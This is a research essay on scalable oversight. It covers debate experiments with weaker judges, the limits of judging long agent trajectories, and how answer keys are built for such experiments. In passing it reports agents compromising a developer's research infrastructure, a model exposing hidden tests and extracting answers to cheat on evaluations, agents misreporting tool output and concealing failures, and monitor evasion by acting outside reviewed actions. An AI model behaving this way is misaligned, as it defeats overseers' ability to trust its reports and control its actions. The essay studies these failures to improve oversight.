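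| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone: debater, judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88%, 91% |
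| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67%, 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are large, though they are in macro-F1, so a 14-point gain doesn't mean that accuracy rose by 14 points. The share of wrong verdicts fell from 19.5% with consultancy to 12.1% with debate for the larger Qwen pairing, from 19.2% to 8.3% for Gemini, and from 30.3% to 19.3% for Opus. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. These errors fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while rejections of correct answers hardly changed.

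Some of the gain on code came from a weakened baseline. The judge had instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test, which made the 35B judge worse at consultancy. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the sounder estimate. With the original prompt and the 122B model as judge, the gain was 3.3 points, and with both changes it was 1.9 points and no longer significant. Across these conditions, macro-F1 with debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85, while consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.82. The researchers did not rerun the grid puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the two other large gains may be inflated too.

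Adding a second, independent consultant that defended its own answer did not improve results the way the critic did. It changed macro-F1 by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points on the larger Qwen pairing and lowered it by 5.6 points on the smaller one. The additional computation therefore probably doesn't explain why debate worked on the code tasks.

### Why debate helped in three pairings and not in two

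In all five pairings, models were better at checking answers than at producing them. Models that solved between 60% and 74% of the problems alone judged between 76% and 91% of answers correctly. The researchers considered this explanation first, but it cannot explain why debate had an effect in only three of the pairings, because it was also true of the other two.

Their explanation is that the critic has to be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than a judge that sees only the problem and the answer. The critic was better in the three successful pairings, but slightly worse in the gpt-oss pairing. In the small Qwen pairing it was better by only 0.7 points, so the judge had almost nothing to learn from it.

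They also concluded that the judge has to check the critic's objection rather than summarise it as testimony. They had Claude Opus read samples of the verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own derivation or trace. The last column of the table shows the result for correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge checked its work in 82% of them after a consultancy, 31% after a debate, and 16% when it saw only the critic's opening statement. Having a second opinion seems to have made this judge check its work less often. No person checked the labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to labelling errors.

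A judge used an objection well on a problem called "Construct a tree". The program receives two numbers, n and s, and must build a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program reported failure if s was less than n. But the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which comes from a star, where every other node hangs directly from the root. For n = 3, that total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program would wrongly accept s = 3 as possible.

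Without a critic, the judge traced only cases the program was likely to get right, namely the three sample inputs from the problem statement and a trivial case with two nodes. All of them worked, so it declared the program correct. The critic then pointed out the bound for the star. The judge worked out the bound for itself, traced n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total would be 5 instead of 3, and rejected the program. It could do this by adding 3, 1 and 1, without being able to solve the problem.

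In the gpt-oss pairing, a judge dismissed an objection that was just as easy to check. The problem was a geometry puzzle about blocking points, and for n = 0 the right answer is 1, because only the origin needs blocking. The program set a variable m to 1, doubled it while it was smaller than n, and printed four times m, so for n = 0 it would print 4. The critic correctly objected that n = 0 would fail, but wrongly claimed that the program would print 0. The judge included n = 0 in its table of checks, but wrote that the program had a special case printing 1, which does not exist, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

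None of the judges could run the program, which would have settled in a second whether it was correct. Critics also sometimes invented errors. On code, between 3% and 11% of their decisions were objections to correct programs, usually supported by a plausible but faulty trace. On the grid puzzles, where a false claim is easier to expose, the figure was under 2%.

The experiment had only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it cannot show that each condition matters separately. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's informal account of the work, also describes the split more simply, as a threshold in the judge's capability. The pairings that benefited were the most capable ones and included both pairings on grid puzzles, so the effects of capability, type of task and the two proposed conditions are hard to separate. The researchers call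 their explanation a hypothesis, and suggest that anyone planning to use debate first test on a small labelled sample whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

The choice of tasks also favoured debate to some extent. In February 2026, Elasky and colleagues had reported experiments on another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, in which judges accepted 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. They attributed this to faults in the benchmark, whose written specifications and tests often disagreed. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. Their explanation may well be right, but they then moved to tasks with clearer right answers and found that debate worked on some of them, so the positive result applies to problems where correctness is unusually well defined.

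The critic was also cooperative. In the coding experiments, the prompts described a collaborative review in which the proposer and the critic could both win, and a critic lost if it objected to a program that the judge accepted. Neither had a reason to deceive. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have used the critic's verdict directly and done about as well. The reason to use a weaker judge is that the developer may not be able to trust the stronger model. This experiment tested whether a judge can make use of good criticism, which is necessary for overseeing a deceptive system but much easier.

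### One objection was enough

Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw a full debate and judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict on between 94% and 99% of questions. The shorter version was also cheaper, at about 2 cents per problem for the larger Qwen pairing, compared with 6 cents for a full debate, not counting the original answer. Together with the earlier results on reading comprehension and the nine tasks of 2024, this is fairly consistent evidence across different models, judges and subjects that further argument rarely changes the verdict once the judge has heard the main objection.

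This result fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which Bob wins by challenging Alice's false count through one smaller claim after another. One plausible reason is that the debaters in these experiments were not trained to win, and Elasky and colleagues note that later speeches might still be useful during training. Another is that the problems were small. A contest program fits on a page, and one failing input is enough to reject it, so the debaters had no need to narrow the dispute. A dispute over several hundred actions by an agent might need more than one exchange to reach something the judge could check, though a critic that could point straight to the bad step would remove that need.

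## What does judging an agent's work require that judging an answer does not?

One argument for moving to agentic tasks is that judges may perform differently on jobs that last for hours. If they do, experiments with short stories and one-page programs may be a poor guide to the supervision developers need.

### How developers use the strongest systems

The usual measure of how long a job an agent can handle is its time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR) defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed half of the time. Length means the time a human expert needs, and the agent may take much less. On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relaying reporting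 by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models remain weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

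OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that between March and October its researchers' agents raised their success rate from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may come from researchers delegating different tasks. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), about two-thirds of the researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times in October, and each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, or about 46 hours of work, since OpenAI counts eight hours as a working day. A researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

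The agents are less reliable than these task lengths suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses company data to estimate that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, and staff there said that research advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). These figures come from AI companies or specialists, so they are a poor guide to how other people use the models.

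Agents' unreliability doesn't weaken the argument from relevance much, because someone still has to find out which jobs went wrong. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) mentions that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. OpenAI faced the same problem in its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), where it used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. So part of the evidence about what agents can do already depends on an AI judge and excludes the cases that were hardest to judge.

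Agents have also exceeded their authority in 2026. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it uses for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

### Turning a trajectory back into a question

One reply is that anyone who judges an agent's work is still answering a question about it. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Jan Leike (2024) described the central problem as binary classification, in which the judge must put each item into one of two classes, without access to the ground truth. His examples were which of two responses is better, whether a statement is true, and "did a human get harmed" during an agent's long trajectory, and he presented all three as the same kind of problem.

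An experimenter could use debate to judge the room-booking agent by waiting until it finishes, saving a log of its actions, and asking a judge whether it did anything harmful. One debater would argue that it did and the other that it did not, each quoting lines from the log. The log would replace the short story in the QuALITY experiments. If that substitution is sound, the question-answering experiments already cover agents.

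Researchers can ask a judge such questions. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR describes having one model review another's actions and flag whether the agent was pursuing another task alongside its assigned one. The reviewer's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models.

Leike's own results, however, came from short answers. At OpenAI, he and his colleagues had people insert bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding requests and describe them, then trained a model to point out such flaws. They then asked people to tell correct programs from faulty ones without running them. Leike called the result a resounding "maybe", since people did better on average with the model's help but the difference could have been noise.

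In another experiment, one model learned to solve school mathematics problems and convince a much smaller model that its solutions were right, while a second learned to pass off wrong solutions as right. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution judged the solutions more accurately as training went on. But the honest model solved fewer problems than it could have if trained only to be correct.

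In both experiments, a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict without an answer key. The experiments show that a trajectory and a mathematics solution can be put in the same form, but they don't show whether a judge who can evaluate one can evaluate the other. A page of algebra and a log of 200 actions differ in length and in how often they contain an error.

### When almost every trajectory is clean

Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad trajectories (its sensitivity is 90%) and clears 90% of good ones (its specificity is 90%). On a test set where half of the items are bad, 90% of its alarms are right. If a fraction p of the trajectories are bad, the share of alarms that are right is

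sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

This share depends heavily on p. The table shows what the judge would do with 10,000 trajectories. The last column repeats the calculation for a judge with the same sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| Bad trajectories | Bad ones caught | Clean ones flagged | Alarms that are right | Alarms that are right at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
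| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 900 | 50% | 91% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 990 | 8% | 48% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 999 | 1% | 8% |

When 1% of trajectories are bad, a judge that scores well on a balanced question set raises eleven false alarms for every real one. Even if it caught every bad trajectory, only 9% of its alarms would be right. The judge has to flag far fewer clean trajectories, only about one in a thousand for nine alarms in ten to be right.

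A second judge could review the alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first judge and its mistakes were independent, 45% of the alarms it confirmed would be correct, but the two-judge system would miss 19% of the bad trajectories. Two copies of the same model probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

Wrong answers were much more common than 1% in the question-answering experiments. Half of the options in a QuALITY debate are wrong, and the stronger models failed at least a quarter of the contest programming problems and grid puzzles.

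Whether this matters depends on what the judge is looking for. Failures to finish the job are common. OpenAI's agents fail slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and at that rate about 91% of the judge's "failed" verdicts would be right. Balanced experiments are a fair guide to error rates in this sort of reward labelling. Serious harm is presumably much rarer. Leike describes a deceptive model that behaves well on most tasks and turns against its developers only in very rare cases. The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the true rate could be far lower.

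But rare failures are a problem for monitoring in general. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in a thousand conversations would create the same difficulty without taking any actions. An experimenter could reproduce it by making one answer in every hundred wrong, or could measure the judge's two error rates on a balanced set and calculate the rest from the formula. That calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same when bad items are rare, which is reasonable for an AI judge that sees each item separately.

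Human reviewers probably become less careful as they judge more of an agent's actions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe "approval fatigue", in which users who keep receiving permission requests from an agent stop paying close attention to what they approve. A reviewer who has just dismissed eleven false alarms is likely to dismiss the twelfth alarm too. The paper also cites evidence that long use of automated systems wears down the skills a reviewer needs. For example, experienced developers who oversee coding agents start to assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests. An experiment in which each volunteer judges a few dozen answers, half of them wrong, would not detect these effects. A long session with rare errors might, even without an agent.

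Short questions have an advantage in measuring a very low false-alarm rate, because that takes many clean items and questions are easier to produce. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used 128 questions per task in 2024. If a judge cleared 128 clean items without a false alarm, the experimenter could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 2.3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean items with no false alarms, and 3,000 long agent trajectories take far more work to produce than 3,000 short answers.

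Trajectory length matters more directly when the judge gives a verdict on every step. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, the chance that it clears every step of a clean 200-step trajectory is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so it would flag about 87% of such trajectories at least once. To keep that figure at 10%, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless step in 1,900.

This assumes that each step is a separate chance to make a mistake, which is too pessimistic. A judge that wrongly flags an unusual file will probably do so each time the agent opens it. If errors came in runs of ten steps, the 200 steps would amount to 20 separate chances, and the judge would flag about 18% of clean trajectories. That is still a lot for a judge whose 1% error rate would look excellent in a question-answering experiment.

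Judging the whole trajectory at once avoids the build-up of false alarms from judging each action separately, but the judge then has to notice one bad action among hundreds of ordinary ones, or several actions that are harmful only in combination. The best judge on Lù and colleagues' harder recordings had a balanced accuracy of 80.9%. If its error rates were the same on successes and failures, and 1% of trajectories were bad, about 4% of its alarms would be right.

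### What the yes-or-no form takes for granted

Someone who oversees an agent has to think of the questions to ask, whereas in a question-answering experiment the experimenter supplies them. Leike's example works because he already knows to ask about harm to a person. For the booking agent, the obvious question is whether the patch stops the software from refusing back-to-back meetings. A judge could answer that correctly and still miss that the agent had also sent the customer list to an outside address. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures in advance, because developers design agents to work without step-by-step instructions.

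An overseer could write a long checklist, but every item adds false alarms. Fifty questions with a false-alarm rate of 1% each would flag about 40% of clean trajectories if the errors were independent. The overseer could instead ask one broad question, such as whether the agent did anything its user would object to. That question has a yes-or-no answer, so judging the agent's work still formally reduces to answering a question. But the judge has to search the whole trajectory without knowing what to look for, then decide whether a reasonable user would object to what it finds.

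Debate might be particularly useful for judging an agent's work. A critic reading a trajectory could point to a suspicious command, much as useful critics of contest programs pointed to inputs the judge had not tried. Existing experiments provide some evidence that a judge can use such an objection. They provide weaker evidence that a critic would find one in a long log, because a contest program either passes its tests or fails them, and the critic knows what kind of fault to look for.

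Another assumption is that the record contains the answer, as the QuALITY stories did. An agent's work is spread over tool calls, messages between components, and files, and Mitchell and colleagues note that some of these change or disappear. They add that even a question as simple-sounding as why an agent chose a particular tool can be unanswerable in practice. If the booking agent overwrote a table of reservations and nobody kept a copy, neither debater can show what the table contained, and a stronger judge wouldn't help. The lost table is like the hidden coin in Irving and colleagues' example.

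Experimenters and developers can fix some of this by recording more. A developer could save a copy of the environment before and after each action, so that software could look up what changed. This would use storage and slow the agent down, but it would require no new idea in oversight. Effects outside the recorded environment are harder to track, since a copy of the booking system won't show what a stranger did with a leaked customer list.

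The agent also writes part of the record. A trajectory usually contains both what the software returned after each action and the agent's own account of its reasons and results, which may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misrepresented the output of their tools, misstated the reasons for their actions, or concealed failures in their reports. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, argued in a series of lectures in November 2026 that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, the agent's account will become less trustworthy as training continues.

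Question experiments include dishonest speakers, and software that labels quotations as verified would work on a log as it did on a story. But the story's author took no part in the debate. To protect the judge in the same way, the log has to come from software that the agent cannot alter. A judge's accuracy on questions doesn't show whether a developer has met this security requirement, and the July incident at OpenAI suggests that developers shouldn't assume they have.

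Agents can also take actions that nobody can undo, and then even a correct verdict on the finished trajectory comes too late. Leike wouldn't want to let an agent act just to see whether it harms someone, and he suggests testing judges on trajectories with planted flaws instead. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people need to assess agents while the agents are running.

This too can become a question, if the judge decides before each action whether it should go ahead. The judge must then give 200 verdicts again, and each false alarm now interrupts the work. It also has less evidence, because it has to predict what each action will do. One compromise is to ask only before actions that are hard to reverse. If there are five of those in 200 steps, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would interrupt about 5% of clean trajectories, which many developers might accept. But they would have to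 identify those actions in advance, and an agent trying to avoid review could look for a harmful action outside the list.

Judging an agent's work reduces quite well to judging an answer when the agent has finished, the record is complete and the agent could not have altered it, and the overseer has a definite question about it. For such cases, the sensible next experiments are question-answering experiments with longer texts, rare failures and a careful count of false alarms. Including a live agent would mostly make them more expensive. The reduction fails when the overseer has to decide what to ask about, or has to approve an action before its effects are known. Experiments on those problems need an agent that is still acting, since its next step may depend on what the overseer asked or allowed.

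## Where would the correct verdict come from in an agentic experiment?

To score a judge, an experimenter has to know the correct verdict. But oversight methods are meant for work that software cannot check, and on such work the experimenter cannot easily tell whether the judge is right. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as a fundamental difficulty of scalable oversight. Elasky and colleagues want to use debate on research proposals and long agentic jobs, but they started with programming problems and grid puzzles so that they could check the judge's verdicts.

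Questions can have the same problem. For example, nobody has an answer key for "Does this experiment show that the model is honest?" The dilemma therefore counts against moving to agents only if agents' work is harder to check than answers to the questions researchers have used so far.

### Sandwiching

The standard reply is that a check can exist without the overseer having access to it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) builds an experimental design on this idea, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021 under the name "sandwiching". The experimenter picks a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model using any technique they like, but without help from the experts or anything the experts have already written.

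Cotra's example is medical advice. A group that includes no clinicians and doesn't consult the medical literature tries to make a language model give only sound advice. Once the group is convinced that it has succeeded, clinicians examine the result. If the advice is bad, the group revises its method and starts again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody could check the advice of a system that outperforms every clinician.

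In their own, simpler experiment, answer keys replaced the experts, and participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter language model. On MMLU exam questions, participants alone and the model alone each scored 57%, and participants with the model scored 75%, against an estimated 90% for experts. On QuALITY, with five minutes per question, participants alone scored 49%, the model alone 59% and the two together 77%, against about 94% for people with no time limit. The participants learned the correct answer after each question, which an overseer of a superhuman system could not do.

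Even this easy version nearly failed. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each task and had to drop one from each group, because that person did better alone (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) than the model. The experiment only works if the model outperforms the participants. As models improve, the gap between the model and the experts is more likely to disappear than the gap between the participants and the model.

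Researchers have started to use the design for tasks other than question answering. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who lacks the software expertise to specify or check what they want. The model writes the requirements document for the software, and an expert who took no part in the writing evaluates it.

Some agentic work is too broad for any one expert to judge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses this with complementary labels, in which an expert says that a particular answer is wrong without having to know the right one. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. Suppose each question has four options and the expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A correct answer from the model will never match the option the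 expert ruled out, and a wrong answer will match it one time in three, so if 5% of the model's answers match, about 15% are wrong. Each of these labels carries less information than an ordinary one. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the experimenter would need about 3.5 times as many for the same precision. The estimated error rate will also be too low if experts tend to rule out the least plausible option, because the model's errors are probably the plausible ones.

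### Five possible answer keys

For the room-booking agent, an experimenter could get the correct verdict in at least five ways.

| Source of the verdict | For the booking agent | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Run tests on the patch | Low per attempt, but engineers have to check the tests | Tests can fail good patches or pass bad ones |
| Final state of the environment | Compare the bookings database with the one that should result | Low once someone has specified the right end state | Ignores the agent's route and anything outside the comparison |
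| Planted faults | Insert a step that sends out the customer list | Moderate, since people have to confirm that each fault is real | Invented faults may not resemble real ones |
| Expert review | Ask the software's maintainers whether they would accept the patch | Hours or days of scarce people's time per item | Experts disagree, and may know whose work they are grading |
| Later outcomes | Wait and see whether the patch causes trouble | Months of delay | Luck, and trouble that nobody notices |

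### How good are the tests?

Most agentic benchmarks rely on tests, and OpenAI's two audits in 2026 found that the best-known ones contain many errors. OpenAI had already screened SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised.

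They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required one specific implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. The 138 were the tasks most likely to be faulty, but the faulty ones alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

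Some of the answers had also leaked. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, presumably because its training data included them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning referred to the release notes for a parameter that the tests required. Leaks cause a further problem in an oversight experiment because the judge is usually a language model too, and it may recognise a correct patch from memory, which would not help it judge new code.

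OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI investigators, with a researcher making the final call, judged 200 of them broken, and five engineers per task, working separately from the AI investigators, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

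The audits are probably better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lax. The SWE-bench Verified audit started with tasks that a model kept failing, and lax tests don't cause failures. On SWE-bench Pro, the fault engineers reported most often was low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. They reported it in 9.4% of tasks, while the AI investigators reported it in 4.1%. The maintainers METR recruited would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, which also suggests that lax tests are common.

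A broken task can still yield the right verdict, so if 30% of tasks are broken, fewer than 30% of verdicts may be wrong. Suppose 15% of verdicts are wrong, at random. A judge who is right 80% of the time will then appear right 71% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time will appear right 78% of the time. The difference falls from ten points to seven. By the usual statistical standards, the experimenter would need about 600 trajectories per protocol to detect it, instead of about 200.

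Errors that are not random can be worse. If the tests and a persuaded judge miss the same bug, the experiment counts the judge's mistake as a correct verdict, and it marks a judge who notices the bug as wrong. Debate could then look worse than consultancy because its critics found real bugs.

### Right results reached the wrong way

A check on the final state of an environment can also pass an agent that reached the right state by a route its developer would not allow. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Some of the model's intermediate submissions included code that exposed the task's hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

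The 50% time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts. Counting them as failures gives an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Checking only final answers would have given the highest estimate, more than twenty times the lowest.

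Even the lowest figure is right only if METR caught all the cheating. To find it, someone had to examine the model's attempts and decide which strategies the task allowed, and that is itself an oversight problem. An experimenter who uses agentic tasks to test monitors may therefore need a good monitor to build the answer key. The best solution is probably to put far more effort into the answer key than the protocol under test would put into a verdict, for example by having several people read a whole trajectory alongside the source code of the test environment. Long tasks are also scarce. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite involve 16 hours or more of work.

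The same gap between result and process appears in mathematics. In pilot debates on olympiad problems, Elasky and colleagues told the judge to assess only the final answer, and models often reached correct answers through steps that made no sense. The researchers suspected memorisation, so they collected problems released within the previous few months, but the same thing happened. They concluded that the written steps did not reflect how the models had found their answers. Their account is informal and gives no figures, so it is unclear how often this happened.

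In a debate experiment, a critic may correctly show that the fourth step of a solution is nonsense, and the judge may then reject the solution. If the final number is right, the judge's verdict still counts as an error under the answer key. The researchers now think that mathematics with a marking scheme for the individual steps would be a better test. An agentic experiment needs something similar, with one verdict on the result and another on how the agent reached it. If the booking agent fixes the bug but deletes an inconvenient test, the result is correct but the method is unacceptable, and a single answer key could not record both verdicts.

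A correct result is also weak evidence of good oversight, because the overseer may just have been lucky. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw AI agents doing programming work. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a great deal. The study concludes that neither activity, nor confidence, nor the correctness of the final product shows whether a person is really overseeing an agent. To tell, the experimenter has to know where the defects are.

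### Planted faults

Experimenters can most easily know where a defect is by planting it themselves. Planting also lets them choose how often defects occur, so they can test a judge at the low rates where false alarms become a problem. AI models can produce the defects with little effort. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), for example, used AI models to generate subtle changes to software, which people then checked.

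But the experimenter knows only about the faults they planted. Suppose 1% of trajectories contain a planted fault and another 1% contain a real one that nobody has noticed. A perfect judge would flag both kinds, and half of its alarms would count as false. This matters little when half of the trajectories are faulty, but it could ruin an experiment on rare failures. Someone has to check the supposedly clean trajectories too, at least the ones that judges flag, and that takes much more work.

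Invented faults may also be the wrong kind. People and current models insert faults that they can think of, while an AI system under training drifts towards faults that its judge misses. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute warn in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that agents' mistakes may not look like human ones. A partial remedy is to have a model search for faults that get past the judge, and test the judge on those. This restores some of the missing training pressure, but how much depends on how good the model is at finding such faults.

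### Experts who already know the answer

Some work has no test and no particular fault to plant, but an expert can still judge whether it is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied on expert judgment in what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, with six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if they were conference reviewers. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

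The authors rejected both agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped promising ideas after small tests and presented weak negative results as findings. One author called the jump from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility claim "a huge leap". Both agents would have passed a test of whether their code ran.

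The evidence about the agents is persuasive, because neither grade was borderline and a second run of one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. But the method has clear limits as a source of answer keys for oversight research. Each paper takes an expert days to grade, which is why the study covers only two. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are publicly sceptical that AI research will soon automate itself.

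Two rejections are also too few to test a judge. The agents had access to AI reviewers, and through about fifteen rounds of revision the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the experts. But a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts on two bad papers, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether theirs was that kind of reviewer. An oversight experiment would also need good papers, perhaps unpublished human ones with the names and other clues to authorship removed.

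Experts' verdicts are also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. If both committees were equally error-prone and their errors were independent, each would be wrong about 15% of the time, and even a perfect judge would match one committee on only about 85% of papers. The equivalent ceiling for QuALITY was about 92.5%. The researchers who wrote an unpublished paper are better qualified to judge it than most conference reviewers, so their verdicts may well be more reliable, but nobody can measure by how much with only one grader per paper.

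### Results that arrive later

Bowkis and colleagues want experiments on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, and they propose two kinds of stand-in task with known ground truth. One is a task that a domain expert can judge easily and a non-expert cannot, as in sandwiching. The other is a completed research problem whose results appeared after the model's training cutoff. The model must make a hard judgement, such as whether a line of work will succeed, and the experimenter already knows how it turned out.

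This second stand-in is attractive because other people have already found the answer. An experimenter could take a finished project, give an agent the notes and code from its first half, and ask a judge to assess the agent's plan for the rest. But the supply of usable projects shrinks with every new model, since each is trained on more of the literature. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier training data, which leaves more results to choose from, but those models are less like the agents people worry about. An agent that can search the web could also look up the outcome, which Kirgis and colleagues avoided by using papers that were not yet public.

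Published results can also be wrong. In 1880 most physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, so a sceptic would have been marked wrong under an answer key taken from that year's journals. Physicists abandoned the ether after experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Results are safer to use when they come from fields where others can quickly repeat the experiment. A good plan can also fail through bad luck, so measuring a judge's skill against outcomes takes many projects.

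### A reason to wait, or work to do first?

Neither stand-in works when no expert can judge the work and no later event will show whether it was correct. Experimenters can show that a protocol helps novices get closer to experts' verdicts, but they then have to assume that it would also help experts get closer to correct verdicts that nobody knows. They have to make the same assumption whether the work is a proof, an essay or an agent's trajectory, so it is not a reason to stay with question answering.

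Answer keys are easier to produce for questions than for agentic tasks, but how much easier depends on the task. For software, the extra work looks manageable. The engineers who went through SWE-bench Pro made about 1,430 task reviews, and 200 agent trajectories with five reviewers each would need 1,000, though each trajectory would take longer to read than a task. For open-ended research, judging 200 papers at several expert days each is beyond most groups, so a few careful case studies are the most anyone should expect for now.

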